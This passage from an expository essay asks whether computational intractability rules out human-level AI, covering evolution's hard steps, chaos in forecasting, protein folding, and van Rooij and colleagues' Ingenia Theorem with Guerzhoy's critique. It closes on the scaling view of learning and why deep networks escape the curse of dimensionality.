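Simulating evolution may also take far more computation than the history of life on Earth suggests. Suppose that evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. In a large enough universe it would still happen somewhere, and the people there would see that evolution had succeeded. People would see the same thing if it succeeded on nearly every such planet. The fact that evolution produced humans therefore doesn't show, on its own, how hard the task was. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

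How much it matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. In their example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Someone finds herself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of the people who exist. Everyone is in those rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so heads is a hundred times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, she should also treat her existence as evidence for tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The two factors cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

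Even without any fossil evidence, the self-indication assumption favours the easy hypothesis about evolution by a factor of about $10^{1000}$. Many people find it hard to accept such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. The self-sampling assumption doesn't settle the question, so biological evidence can still affect the answer.

Abilities that evolved more than once provide some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, since selection effects only guarantee that they evolved in humanity's own line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. This suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal is not extraordinarily hard. These examples don't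 show the same for the first nervous systems, which all these animals inherited, or for the step from clever animals to people.

The timing of human evolution is also evidence of how many unlikely steps it needed. A step counts as hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If evolution has to complete $n$ hard steps in order, then among the planets where it finishes in time, a fraction of about $0.8^n$ finish in the first four-fifths of the habitable period. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of successful planets would be that early, and with a hundred, practically none. So evolution could plausibly have needed a handful of hard steps, but not hundreds. The model also implies, with high confidence, that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees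 separated.

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post by the user Squark on the forum LessWrong, treats the design of an AGI as a search for the program with the highest score on a mathematical measure of intelligence. It conjectures that the time needed grows exponentially with the program's length. Evolution had far less time than that, so the post concludes that it must have been lucky. Squark suggests that the human mind combines an "easy" part, which natural selection could improve gradually, with a "hard" part, which appeared by chance in a chimp-like ancestor. Engineers cannot count on such luck, so they would have to reverse engineer the hard part from the brain and could then improve only the easy part.

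Squark supported the conjecture with analogies to NP-complete problems but gave no proof. Commenters objected that a machine can match people without being the best program of its length, and that worst-case hardness may not apply. Another pointed out that luck was needed only once, and that every human embryo now builds a thinking brain from a modest number of genes, by a repeatable process that scientists can study. Squark later added a note calling the post's treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified".

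Language models have since undermined the practical conclusion. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers, far too many to search blindly, but its training took only about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Shulman and Bostrom's rerun of evolution would take about $3 \times 10^{44}$ with the simple neurons. A model trained with 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-3 would use $10^{17}$ times less than the rerun, and its developers would not need any data from a brain scan.

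Squark could reply that these models learned from human writing, which already contains the products of the hard part. If so, their success is weak evidence about how lucky evolution was. But it also means that engineers can benefit from evolution's luck without repeating it, and that text is much easier to copy from than brain tissue.

### Chaos and the limits of forecasting

A machine has to act in a world that is hard to predict, however it acquires its intelligence. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather using numbers from a printout, which had rounded one of them from 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run matched the old one at first, then drifted away until the two no longer resembled each other. Systems in which tiny differences grow like this are called chaotic.

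Suppose errors in a forecast double every two days. An initial error $e$ then grows to $e \times 2^{t/2}$ after $t$ days, until the forecast is no better than a guess. Forecasting two days further ahead with the same accuracy requires halving the initial error. Forecasting ten days further ahead requires measurements 32 times as precise, and thirty days further ahead requires measurements about 33,000 times as precise. The real atmosphere is even harder to forecast, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster. Lorenz concluded that detailed forecasts cannot reach beyond about two weeks, however good the instruments.

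Chaos differs from a combinatorial explosion because the main difficulty is measurement. A computer needs only one more binary digit to halve the error, but nobody can measure precisely enough to supply that digit. More intelligence would not help, so chaos limits a superhuman machine about as strictly as it limits a weather service.

Hurricane forecasts show that there is still room for improvement below that limit. Conventional models calculate the weather from equations of physics, while newer ones learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. The US National Hurricane Center began using the newer kind in June 2025. In a preliminary tally of that year's Atlantic season by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by about 300 km on average, less than half the error of the main American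 physics model. AFP (2026), in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, reports that DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that as of early September 2026 DeepMind's model had beaten the center's official track forecasts by up to 30 per cent at five days.

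A gain of one day is large in a field that had been gaining about a day per decade, but its size is consistent with chaos. If errors double every two days, cutting the initial error by 30 per cent extends the forecast by one day. Learned models have removed some of the avoidable error, but gaining another day will require cutting the remaining initial error by another 30 per cent.

An intelligent agent can manage with forecasts like these because it does not have to list every possible future. Forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting points and count how often the storm hits a given city. As with random tests of a machine, the accuracy depends on the number of runs, not the number of possibilities, and 1,000 runs usually estimate the chance of a hit to within about three percentage points. An agent can also correct itself as it goes. A driver does not know where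 the surrounding cars will be in ten minutes, but checks their positions every second.

Chaos also helps explain Landgrebe and Smith's remark about exponential deviation. A software copy of someone's brain might well diverge from the original within moments, but it could still think like a person, just as a weather simulation still produces realistic weather after it has diverged from the real weather.

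### Protein folding

Protein folding is a good test of these arguments because it combines an astronomical number of possibilities, a proof that the problem is hard, and a machine that succeeded anyway. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a chain of 150 amino acids has about $10^{300}$ possible shapes. Real proteins often fold within seconds, so by his reckoning they could pass through at most about $10^8$ of them. This contrast became known as Levinthal's paradox.

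Proteins can fold quickly because some positions are more stable than others, which biases the search toward the correct shape. A chain of 100 links with three positions each has $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, possible shapes. If each link is more stable in its correct position regardless of the others' positions, the links can settle separately, in at most 300 trials. Real amino acids affect one another, so the true process lies between a blind search and independent settling. Robert Zwanzig, Attila Szabo and Biman Bagchi calculated in 1992 that even a small energy advantage for correct local positions is enough to reduce the folding time to a biologically realistic level.

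Complexity theorists nevertheless proved that folding is hard in simplified models. In the best-known model, each amino acid either repels or attracts water, the chain lies on a grid, and the task is to find the fold with the most contacts between water-repelling units. In 1998, two groups showed that this is NP-hard, one for two-dimensional grids and the other for three-dimensional ones. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can quickly find the best fold for every sequence, and it would be very surprising if nature could. But the theorems cover every possible sequence, and living things use only a tiny fraction of them. A protein that took a million years to fold would be useless to an organism, so evolution has mostly kept sequences that fold easily. Some proteins still need help from others to fold, and some misfold and cause disease.

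DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 took advantage of this selection. In the 2020 round of a regular competition, the organisers gave each team the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scientists regard about 90 as comparable to a laboratory result. One of its main clues comes from related proteins in other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so pairs that vary together are probably close together. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute have since published predicted shapes for over 200 million proteins.

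AlphaFold did not refute the hardness theorems, since it offers no guarantee for arbitrary sequences. It predicts a protein's final shape without simulating folding, and gives little information about the path the protein takes to get there. Many proteins have no single fixed shape, and a single predicted structure can be misleading for those. AlphaFold also learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters determined over five decades, and its predictions tend to be less reliable for proteins with few known relatives.

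## The claimed proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

AlphaFold and language models both learn from examples. But learning may face a combinatorial explosion of its own, because a learner has to pick one program from many candidates. There are about $10^{301}$ strings of 1,000 bits, and any of them might encode a program that fits the examples. Theorists have known since the 1980s that some learning problems are intractable under standard assumptions. In 2024 a group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij applied this kind of result to human behaviour, and claimed to have proved that nobody can in practice build human-like AI by machine learning.

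### Earlier hardness results

Most of this work uses a definition of learnability that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives examples, each consisting of an input and the label an unknown rule gives it. The learner must find, in polynomial time, a rule that will probably be right about most new inputs. It must succeed whichever rule in a given class produced the labels, and however the inputs are distributed.

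In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training can be hard even for a neural network with three units. Two units each divide the inputs with a flat boundary, and the third combines their answers. Deciding whether any settings of this network fit a given set of labelled examples is NP-complete when the number of input variables can grow. So if P ≠ NP, no fast training method can always find settings that fit all the examples when such settings exist.

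They also described a network that is hard to train but becomes easier with a more powerful representation. Leonard Pitt and Valiant found the same effect in logical rules with three alternatives, such as "(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and f)". Finding a rule of this form that fits the examples is NP-hard. But every such rule is equivalent to a list of conditions like "a or c or e", all of which must hold. With 100 variables there are about 1.3 million possible conditions. A learner can start with all of them and strike out each one that a positive example violates, which takes very little time.

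Michael Kearns and Valiant proved in 1989 that, for richer rules, no change of representation helps if certain codes are secure. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt a million messages and use them as labelled examples, with the encrypted text as the input and a bit of the original as the label. A learner that could predict that bit for new messages even slightly better than guessing would weaken the code. Yet the decryption rule is short and quick to apply with the key, and Kearns and Valiant showed that ordinary logical formulas can express such rules.

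Collecting more data does not help with problems like these. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) distinguishes them from milder cases, in which more examples make a slow learner fast.

### Dr Ingenia's task

Mathematicians built those rules to be hard. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) consider human behaviour instead. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who collects situations, each paired with something a person did in it, and then looks for a program that behaves similarly. A situation is a string of up to $n$ bits, which might encode a conversation so far, and a behaviour is a string of some fixed length.

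Van Rooij and colleagues make her job as easy as they can, so that anything that defeats her should also defeat real engineers:

- Her data contain no noise, errors or irrelevant details, and she can draw random samples whenever she likes.
- She may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet.
- A program that does what she wants exists, and it fits in her computer's memory.
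- Her method has to succeed only occasionally, and the program it finds has to beat chance only slightly.

The formal version of her task is called AI-by-Learning. Let $B$ be the set of all possible behaviours and $B_s$ the set of those that a person might display in situation $s$. If ten out of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like, a program that picks at random will be human-like 1 per cent of the time. Dr Ingenia has to find a program $A$, no longer than $K$ bits, for which

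$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

In words, the program's probability of doing something human-like must exceed the chance level by at least $\epsilon(n)$. This margin must be "non-negligible", meaning that for large $n$ it is at least $1/n^d$ for some fixed power $d$. With $d = 2$ and situations of 1,000 bits, the margin is one in a million. If each situation has two possible behaviours and only one is human-like, a program that chooses it 50.0001 per cent of the time meets the requirement. Her method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its probability of success is non-negligible in the same sense.

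### How the proof works

The proof relies on a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues admit is somewhat unnatural and has no special connection with thought. The solver can draw samples of $n$-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and knows that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of at most $k$ bits always gives the right label.
2. No program of at most $k$ bits does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

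The solver has to say which case holds. Even a tiny advantage over one half counts as "noticeably" better here. In case 2, no program's success rate exceeds one half by more than $1/2^{n^{1-\delta}}$, where $\delta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. For strings of 1,000 bits and $\delta = 0.1$, that is less than $10^{-150}$.

Perfection and coin-tossing sound easy to tell apart, but the solver cannot try every program. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that telling them apart is NP-hard, which settled a question that had been open for about three decades. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

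1. Suppose that some method solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set the length limit $K$ to $k$.
3. Run the method on samples, so that it produces a program.
4. Test this program on fresh samples and count its correct answers.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and keep the best program.
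6. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "case 1". Otherwise, answer "case 2".

In case 1 a perfect program exists, so the method must sometimes find a program that beats chance. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, ten million runs will almost certainly include a success. Detecting an advantage of one in a million takes tens of trillions of test samples for each program. These numbers are enormous, but they grow only polynomially with $n$. In case 2 no program of the permitted length can pass the test. The procedure therefore solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which is the contradiction. Van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia Theorem.

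The contradiction depends on the unproven assumption that some problems in NP can't be solved efficiently even by computers that make random choices and may occasionally err. Theorists write this as NP ⊄ BPP, and most of them believe it. The weaker assumption that P ≠ NP is not quite enough, because both Hirahara's proof and the procedure above use random choices.

### From the theorem to "decoys"

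Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-like AI is possible in principle but infeasible in practice. They consider it astronomically unlikely that engineers will build anything like a human mind within the next few decades. They argue that calling AGI inevitable would require a fast method guaranteed to find it, which their theorem rules out. They apply the same conclusion to single abilities such as language or reasoning. Building a mind in pieces would not help, because a fast way to build the pieces and join them would be a fast way to build the whole.

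They conclude that no existing system can have solved the problem, because each came from a fast method or from a slow one that its developers cut short. At best, they argue, such a system is a "decoy", which seems human in casual tests but fails rigorous ones. However much AI improves, they write, it will be "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations". They worry mainly that psychologists will mistake decoys for explanations of the mind. They want AI to supply concepts for theories of thinking, and reject what they call "makeism", the belief that one can explain a mind by building one.

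A program can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right in nearly all of them. There are about $10^{30}$ situations that can be described in 100 bits, so a program that is right in 99 per cent of them is wrong in about $10^{28}$.

A bigger difficulty is that the theorem sets a low bar for success. If human behaviour were as hard to learn as the theorem's worst cases, no fast training method could produce a system that predicts people even slightly better than chance. But language models easily beat chance. In 2020 OpenAI tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a collection of passages whose last word people can usually guess after reading the whole passage. GPT-3 supplied the right word 76 per cent of the time without seeing any sample questions. It chose from a vocabulary of about 50,000 words and word fragments, so a random guess would almost never have been right.

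Van Rooij and colleagues can correctly answer that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex, and that it allows success in simple ones. But this means it can't be used to predict what happens at any particular size. As with OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm, a result about very large inputs may reveal little about real ones. The Ingenia Theorem doesn't provide the numbers needed to show that the systems of the next few decades must fail.

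### Telling dark images from bright ones

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a more basic error in the second step of the proof. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that van Rooij and colleagues use $\mathcal{D}$ for two different things. They introduce it as the distribution of situations and human behaviours in Dr Ingenia's task, but in the proof it is any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method that learns from human behaviour might fail completely on Hirahara's strings and labels, in which case the procedure would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

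Guerzhoy tests the argument on an easy task. A learner has to label images "dark" if their average brightness is below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, and "bright" if it is above. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels takes up 80,000 bits, so the number of possible images has 24,083 digits. Yet the learner only has to average each image's 10,000 pixel values and find the dividing line. After 1,000 labelled images, it can put the line anywhere between the brightest "dark" image and the darkest "bright" one. On average, only about two in 1,000 new images will fall in that gap, where the learner might mislabel them.

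The six steps do not produce a contradiction when this task replaces AI-by-Learning. A fast method for the task exists, so the supposition in step 1 is true. Step 2 gives the method some strings whose labels have nothing to do with brightness. The method finds no useful dividing line, its programs do no better than chance, and the procedure outputs "case 2" even when a perfect program exists. The procedure therefore doesn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance. If step 2 were legitimate for human behaviour, it would be legitimate here too, and the proof would show that nobody can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

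The example also undermines the idea that the learner fails because the situation is complex. An image of a million pixels has 100 times as many bits as one of 10,000, but it is just as easy to label.

Guerzhoy makes the same argument about ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that a neural network learned to classify well in 2012. The proof uses no fact about people, so substituting "classifying ImageNet" for "human-like behaviour" throughout would show that this task is intractable too. Either the formal definitions fail to capture what "intractable" means, or the proof is flawed, or the network did something intractable. The brightness task makes the last option hard to believe.

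One possible defence is that the proof allows only distributions that a fast program can sample from. Guerzhoy finds this point implied in the paper and in a social-media post by van Rooij. Human behaviour presumably meets this condition if brains are efficient computers, but so does a great deal that no human would do, such as producing endless ungrammatical gibberish.

His objection also applies to the claim that Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions make the theorem a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Clean data and unlimited choice of method make her job easier, but she must be able to learn any distribution she might meet, while real engineers need to learn only one. Her task may therefore be harder than theirs, in which case its difficulty would not be a lower bound on the difficulty of theirs.

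### Three barriers to a repair

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. He identifies three barriers to repairing the proof but leaves open whether someone could overcome them, and he does not claim that AGI is learnable.

A reduction needs an exact target, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "human-like". The formula above refers to the set of behaviours that a person might display, which no one can write down. Human behaviour does not appear to be so arbitrary that the definition hardly matters, since people's sentences mostly follow a grammar and their chess moves follow the rules of chess. The details of a definition can also change how hard a task is. *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* reports that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are types of rule for which learning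 to label examples is hard but learning to create them is easy.

A critic could try to avoid this problem by finding a human behaviour that is provably unlearnable, such as encrypting messages. With a one-time pad, the sender adds a secret random digit to each digit of the message, and no learner can predict the result without seeing the pad. No person can predict it either, so a machine that fails at this does not fall short of human ability. The task becomes easy if the training data include the pad and the sender's working.

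Guerzhoy expects similar trouble with other algorithms that people carry out. Human working memory is small, so people use pen and paper for long calculations, and the intermediate steps they write down may help a learner. Programmers have probably written code for the complicated algorithms people are known to follow, and a learner with this code in its data does not have to work out the algorithm from its results. To repair the proof, someone would have to find a part of human behaviour that is both hard to learn and important for intelligence.

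The third barrier is inductive bias, every learning system's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Without any such preference, learning is impossible. Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight three-bit strings, and a learner has seen seven of the labels. Two rules fit those labels, and they disagree about the eighth. Averaged over all possible rules, every learner gets the eighth label right exactly half the time. Results of this kind are called "no free lunch" theorems.

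Real problems involve only some of the possible rules, so some biases work much better than others. Convolutional networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, are built to detect the same small patterns anywhere in a picture, which suits photographs well. Structured functions are often learnable with the right bias, so a proof that human behaviour is unlearnable would have to rule out every bias that might suit it. Guerzhoy grants that engineers may never find a suitable bias for AGI, but argues that nobody has proved they can't.

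### The limit on the program's length

Hirahara's paper reveals another gap, which would remain even if human behaviour were arbitrary. In his version of case 1, the labels follow a parity rule, so each label shows whether the number of 1s at certain positions in the string is odd. Such a rule is easy to learn. Each example gives one equation about which positions count, and Gaussian elimination, a systematic way of solving simultaneous equations, finds a rule that satisfies them all. With strings of 100 bits, about 740 examples are enough to be 99 per cent sure of finding a rule that is right at least 90 per cent of the time.

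As Hirahara notes, it is easy to find a rule that fits but hard to decide whether a small program can express one. Recording which of the $n$ positions count takes one bit per position, so a program slightly longer than $n$ bits can always contain the rule. The problem is therefore hard only when the limit on the program's length is below roughly $n$ bits, the length of a single situation.

Machine learning works under the opposite conditions, with programs much larger than their inputs. GPT-3's 175 billion adjustable numbers take up nearly three trillion bits at the usual precision, while the longest text it could read at once is about 32,000 bits. Van Rooij and colleagues allow Dr Ingenia to buy more memory if she needs it. If she bought enough for a program slightly longer than one situation, all of Hirahara's hard cases would be easy for her.

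The general conclusion still holds, because rules based on secure codes remain hard to learn however much memory is available. But a theorem about those rules has to assume that secure codes exist, which is a stronger assumption than NP ⊄ BPP. Such a theorem would also add little to what Kearns and Valiant proved in 1989. Nobody has shown that learning is NP-hard when the learner may answer with any efficient program, and Hirahara describes fundamental obstacles to proving it.

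### The 2026 restatement

In June 2026 van Rooij and Guest restated the result for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (*Current Directions in Psychological Science*). They write that the sun will die before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Radboud University's press release about the article, van Rooij says that technology companies "won't even be able to get close", even with astronomical resources.

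In their preprint, van Rooij and Guest treat the theorem as settled and do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. In a footnote that bears on his examples, however, they concede that AI systems may predict or mimic what people do on "well-circumscribed tasks", and maintain only that the systems cannot do so across all domains. The journal version is slightly more cautious. It changes the claim that AI systems "cannot possibly" approximate human behaviour reliably to "cannot realistically", and adds that this means reliability across domains.

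This qualification does not answer Guerzhoy, because the proof treats narrow tasks and general ones alike. In the six steps, every situation is a string of bits and there are only two possible behaviours. That description fits sorting images by brightness as well as it fits anything people do. General behaviour may be harder to learn than narrow tasks, but that claim needs support from outside the theorem.

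### How people manage to learn

The theorem applies to every fast learning method, so if the brain is a computer, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, the theorem applies to children too. Children learn a language and customs within a few years, largely from the behaviour of other people. At least one kind of learner can therefore learn a great deal of human behaviour from a modest amount of data.

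Van Rooij and colleagues' intractability result applies to finding a program that behaves like a human, not to running one. They allow every program that Dr Ingenia considers to run in polynomial time, so the result is compatible with human thinking being fast. A child does not have to start the search from scratch, because it is born with a human brain, which already contains much of what the search would have to find.

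Evolution must then have found the brain, but some of the same researchers, including van Rooij, have argued that this explanation is incomplete. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) examines three theories of how people think efficiently: that they make the best use of limited resources, that they have a toolbox of heuristics, and that their minds consist of specialised modules. All three rely on evolution to have produced an efficient design, and Rich and her colleagues argue that evolving such a design faces the same challenge from intractability.

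Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, objects that the Earth is a physical system that produced creatures who use language. If producing them is intractable for every physical process unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Given that choice, he would rather doubt that P ≠ NP. There is a less drastic possibility, which fits his own reply to the theorem. Evolution only had to find one kind of mind that worked, in a world with a great deal of structure, which may have been much easier than solving the general learning problem.

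Van Rooij and Guest also apply their limits to scientists. They cite *How hard is cognitive science?* (Rich, de Haan and colleagues, 2021), which models the task of inferring the processes behind a system's behaviour and analyses how hard it is. Van Rooij and Guest conclude that no fast and reliable procedure for producing theories exists, so scientists can only propose theories, often bad ones, and analyse them slowly. Yet science makes progress this way. Engineers also propose designs and test them, so the lack of a guaranteed method is no reason to think that they must fail.

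### What a proof about people would need

The theorem concerns the task of taking samples from a distribution that a fast program can generate, plus a limit on program length, and finding a program within that limit that beats chance by a non-negligible margin, whenever one exists. If NP ⊄ BPP, no polynomial-time method can do this for every such distribution and every limit. According to Guerzhoy, the main point, that some efficient functions are unlearnable, has been well known since Valiant's work in 1984.

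Replacing "any distribution" with "the distribution of human behaviour" makes the theorem false. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that human behaviour comes from a computation, and their result is supposed to hold even if that computation is fast. Some particular program then generates the behaviour. A "learning method" could ignore its data and print that program. If the program fits within the length limit, this method solves Dr Ingenia's problem immediately. Nobody knows which program to print, but formal tractability requires only that a fast method exists. A single fixed target can therefore never be intractable in the formal sense, for the same reason that a single satisfiability formula can't be.

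A critic would therefore have to describe a large family of possible minds that includes the human mind, and prove that no fast method can learn most of them, not just the hardest one. Theorists have begun to connect learning with this kind of hardness on average. Hirahara and Nanashima's *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland* proves that NP contains problems that are hard on average if and only if it is hard on average to estimate how short a program for predicting certain data can be. But the data in the theorem come from abstract distributions and have no particular connection with people.

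The critic would then have to argue that human minds are typical of the family, even though evolution selected them and children learn from one another. The proof would also have to account for what engineers know beyond samples of behaviour. They can give a learner a bias that suits language or vision, or let it practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. To support a forecast about the next few decades, the proof would need actual numbers for situations as large as those people deal with.

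## The reply from learning and scale

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem covers every rule that a fast program can generate, but engineers only need to learn the rules that hold in the real world. Many of them think they already have a general learning method that, with enough data and computation, can find the knowledge Lighthill expected people to supply.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding successful behaviour), gave this view its best-known form in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that seventy years of AI research favour general methods that use a lot of computation over methods that build in human knowledge. He attributed this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers improve a program fastest during a typical project of a few years by adding what they know about the subject, but over a longer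 period a simpler program with vastly more computation overtakes it.

Sutton recalls that most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when massive, deep search beat Kasparov. He tells similar stories about Go, computer vision and speech recognition. In the 1970s, statistical speech recognition programs that did much more computation beat programs that encoded knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. He concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows.

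Deep Blue is a mixed example, since people wrote its 8,000 scoring features. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better one. In 2017 it started from the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and by playing against itself it learned to beat the best existing programs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected to Sutton's essay within days. He argued that people had only moved their ingenuity elsewhere, for example into the assumptions built into convolutional networks. The economist Brad DeLong, who reprinted Sutton's essay in 2025, agreed that general methods keep winning but asked how wide a range of problems this holds for.

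DeLong's question matters because cheaper computation cannot overcome exponential growth by itself. If the cost of computation halves every two years, forty years of progress add only 20 to the largest manageable $n$ for a task that takes $2^n$ steps. Sutton can be right only about problems where the number of steps grows much more slowly than $2^n$, and learning from examples does not look like one of them.

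### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose a program has to predict the price of a house from its floor area, and the programmer knows only that similar houses have similar prices. They can divide the range of floor areas into ten intervals and collect one example for each. If the age of the house also matters, ten intervals for each input make a grid of 100 cells, and the program needs 100 examples. With $d$ inputs there are $10^d$ cells. Eight inputs give 100 million, and a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, which has 784 inputs, gives $10^{784}$.

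The mathematician Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality in the 1950s. A learner that compares each new case with the most similar old ones faces the same problem. If examples are spread evenly over the range of a single input, the nearest 1 per cent lie within about 1 per cent of that range. With ten inputs, a cube that holds 1 per cent of the examples has to cover 63 per cent of the range of every input, so even the most similar examples can still differ widely from the new case in almost every respect.

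Smoothness helps to some extent. *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016) reviews results on shallow networks, which have a single layer of units between input and output. Such a network needs about $\epsilon^{-n/m}$ units to approximate any function of $n$ inputs to within an error of $\epsilon$, where $m$ is the number of times the function can be differentiated without its derivatives becoming too large. For eight inputs and an error of 0.1, that is $10^8$ units if $m$ is 1 and $10^4$ if $m$ is 2. For 784 inputs, $m$ would have to be in the hundreds for the number of units to be practical. No method does better for arbitrary functions of this kind, so a learner has to use some property of the function besides smoothness.

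### Functions built from small parts

The extra knowledge might be that the function consists of simple parts. Poggio and colleagues give an example with eight inputs:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Round 1:}\quad & u_1 = g_1(x_1,x_2),\quad u_2 = g_2(x_3,x_4),\quad u_3 = g_3(x_5,x_6),\quad u_4 = g_4(x_7,x_8)\\
\text{Round 2:}\quad & v_1 = g_5(u_1,u_2),\quad v_2 = g_6(u_3,u_4)\\
\text{Round 3:}\quad & y = g_7(v_1,v_2)
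\end{aligned}$$

The calculation works like a knockout tournament. Four functions each combine two inputs, two more each combine two of those results, and a last one combines the final pair. Each of the seven functions has only two inputs.

A deep network, which has several layers, can be laid out in the same way. If $m$ is 1, each part takes about $\epsilon^{-2}$ units, so a function of $n$ inputs takes about $(n-1)\epsilon^{-2}$ units instead of the $\epsilon^{-n}$ that a shallow network needs. With eight inputs and an error of 0.1, and ignoring constants, the deep network needs 700 units and the shallow one 100 million. With 1,000 inputs, they need 99,900 and $10^{1000}$. As with subgoals in a search, the saving comes from adding the sizes of the parts instead of multiplying them.

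The designer does not have to know the exact layout of the function, as long as the network's connections include it. Poggio and colleagues tested which built-in assumption matters most by training image classifiers of several designs. In two designs, each unit took input from only a small patch of the layer below. One used the same detectors everywhere, as convolutional networks normally do, and the other learned separate detectors for every position. Both did much better than networks whose units were connected to the whole picture. So Brooks was right that people had supplied an assumption, but its most important part, that nearby things should be combined first, was very general.

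The theorem counts the units in a network, not the examples needed to train it, and it shows that a good network exists without showing that training will find it. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) addresses the number of examples. According to a standard formula, if a function of $d$ inputs can be differentiated only once, the best learner's squared error falls in proportion to the number of examples raised to the power $-2/(2+d)$. With 100 inputs, halving the error takes about $2 \times 10^{15}$ times as many examples. For functions built from parts, the paper proves that the speed of learning depends on the number of inputs to the largest part. If no part has more than two inputs, halving the error takes only four times as many examples by the same formula.

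Two harder questions are whether training finds the right network and why real problems should consist of small parts. Poggio and colleagues could offer only conjectures about the second.

### Why the world may be easy to learn

*Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) proposes an answer from physics. There are $256^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible grey images of a million pixels, so a complete table of how likely each one is to show a cat would have far more entries than there are atoms in the universe. Yet networks with a few million adjustable numbers can recognise cats. Lin and colleagues call this a "combinatorial swindle" because multiplication replaces exponentiation, so the network needs something like $256 \times 1{,}000{,}000$ numbers.

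They argue that the swindle works because the laws of physics are simple in ways that networks can use. Their example is a microphone that measures air pressure at $n$ successive moments. Suppose the logarithm of the probability of a recording is a polynomial in these measurements:

- If the polynomial has degree 2, it takes $(n+1)(n+2)/2$ numbers to describe, or 501,501 for 1,000 measurements.
- If each measurement also affects only its neighbours in time, $2n$ numbers are enough, which is 2,000.
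- If the same rule holds at every moment, three numbers are enough.

Low-degree polynomials are common in physics. The equations for magnets, fluids and electromagnetism correspond to polynomials of degree 2 to 4. The standard model of particle physics has only 32 adjustable numbers.

Complicated things also arise in stages, which explains why depth helps. Atoms form molecules and molecules form cells, and an artist who draws a kitten chooses a pose before drawing the fur. A deep network can undo such a process one stage at a time. Lin and colleagues prove that a network with a single layer needs at least $2^n$ units to multiply $n$ numbers, which is over four billion for 32 numbers. A deep network can multiply them in pairs with four units for each multiplication, or 124 in all.

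This explanation fits physical measurements better than language or law. Lin and colleagues concede that data made by people are probably more complicated, and claim only that such data should resemble natural data much more than random data. They name cryptography as the exception.

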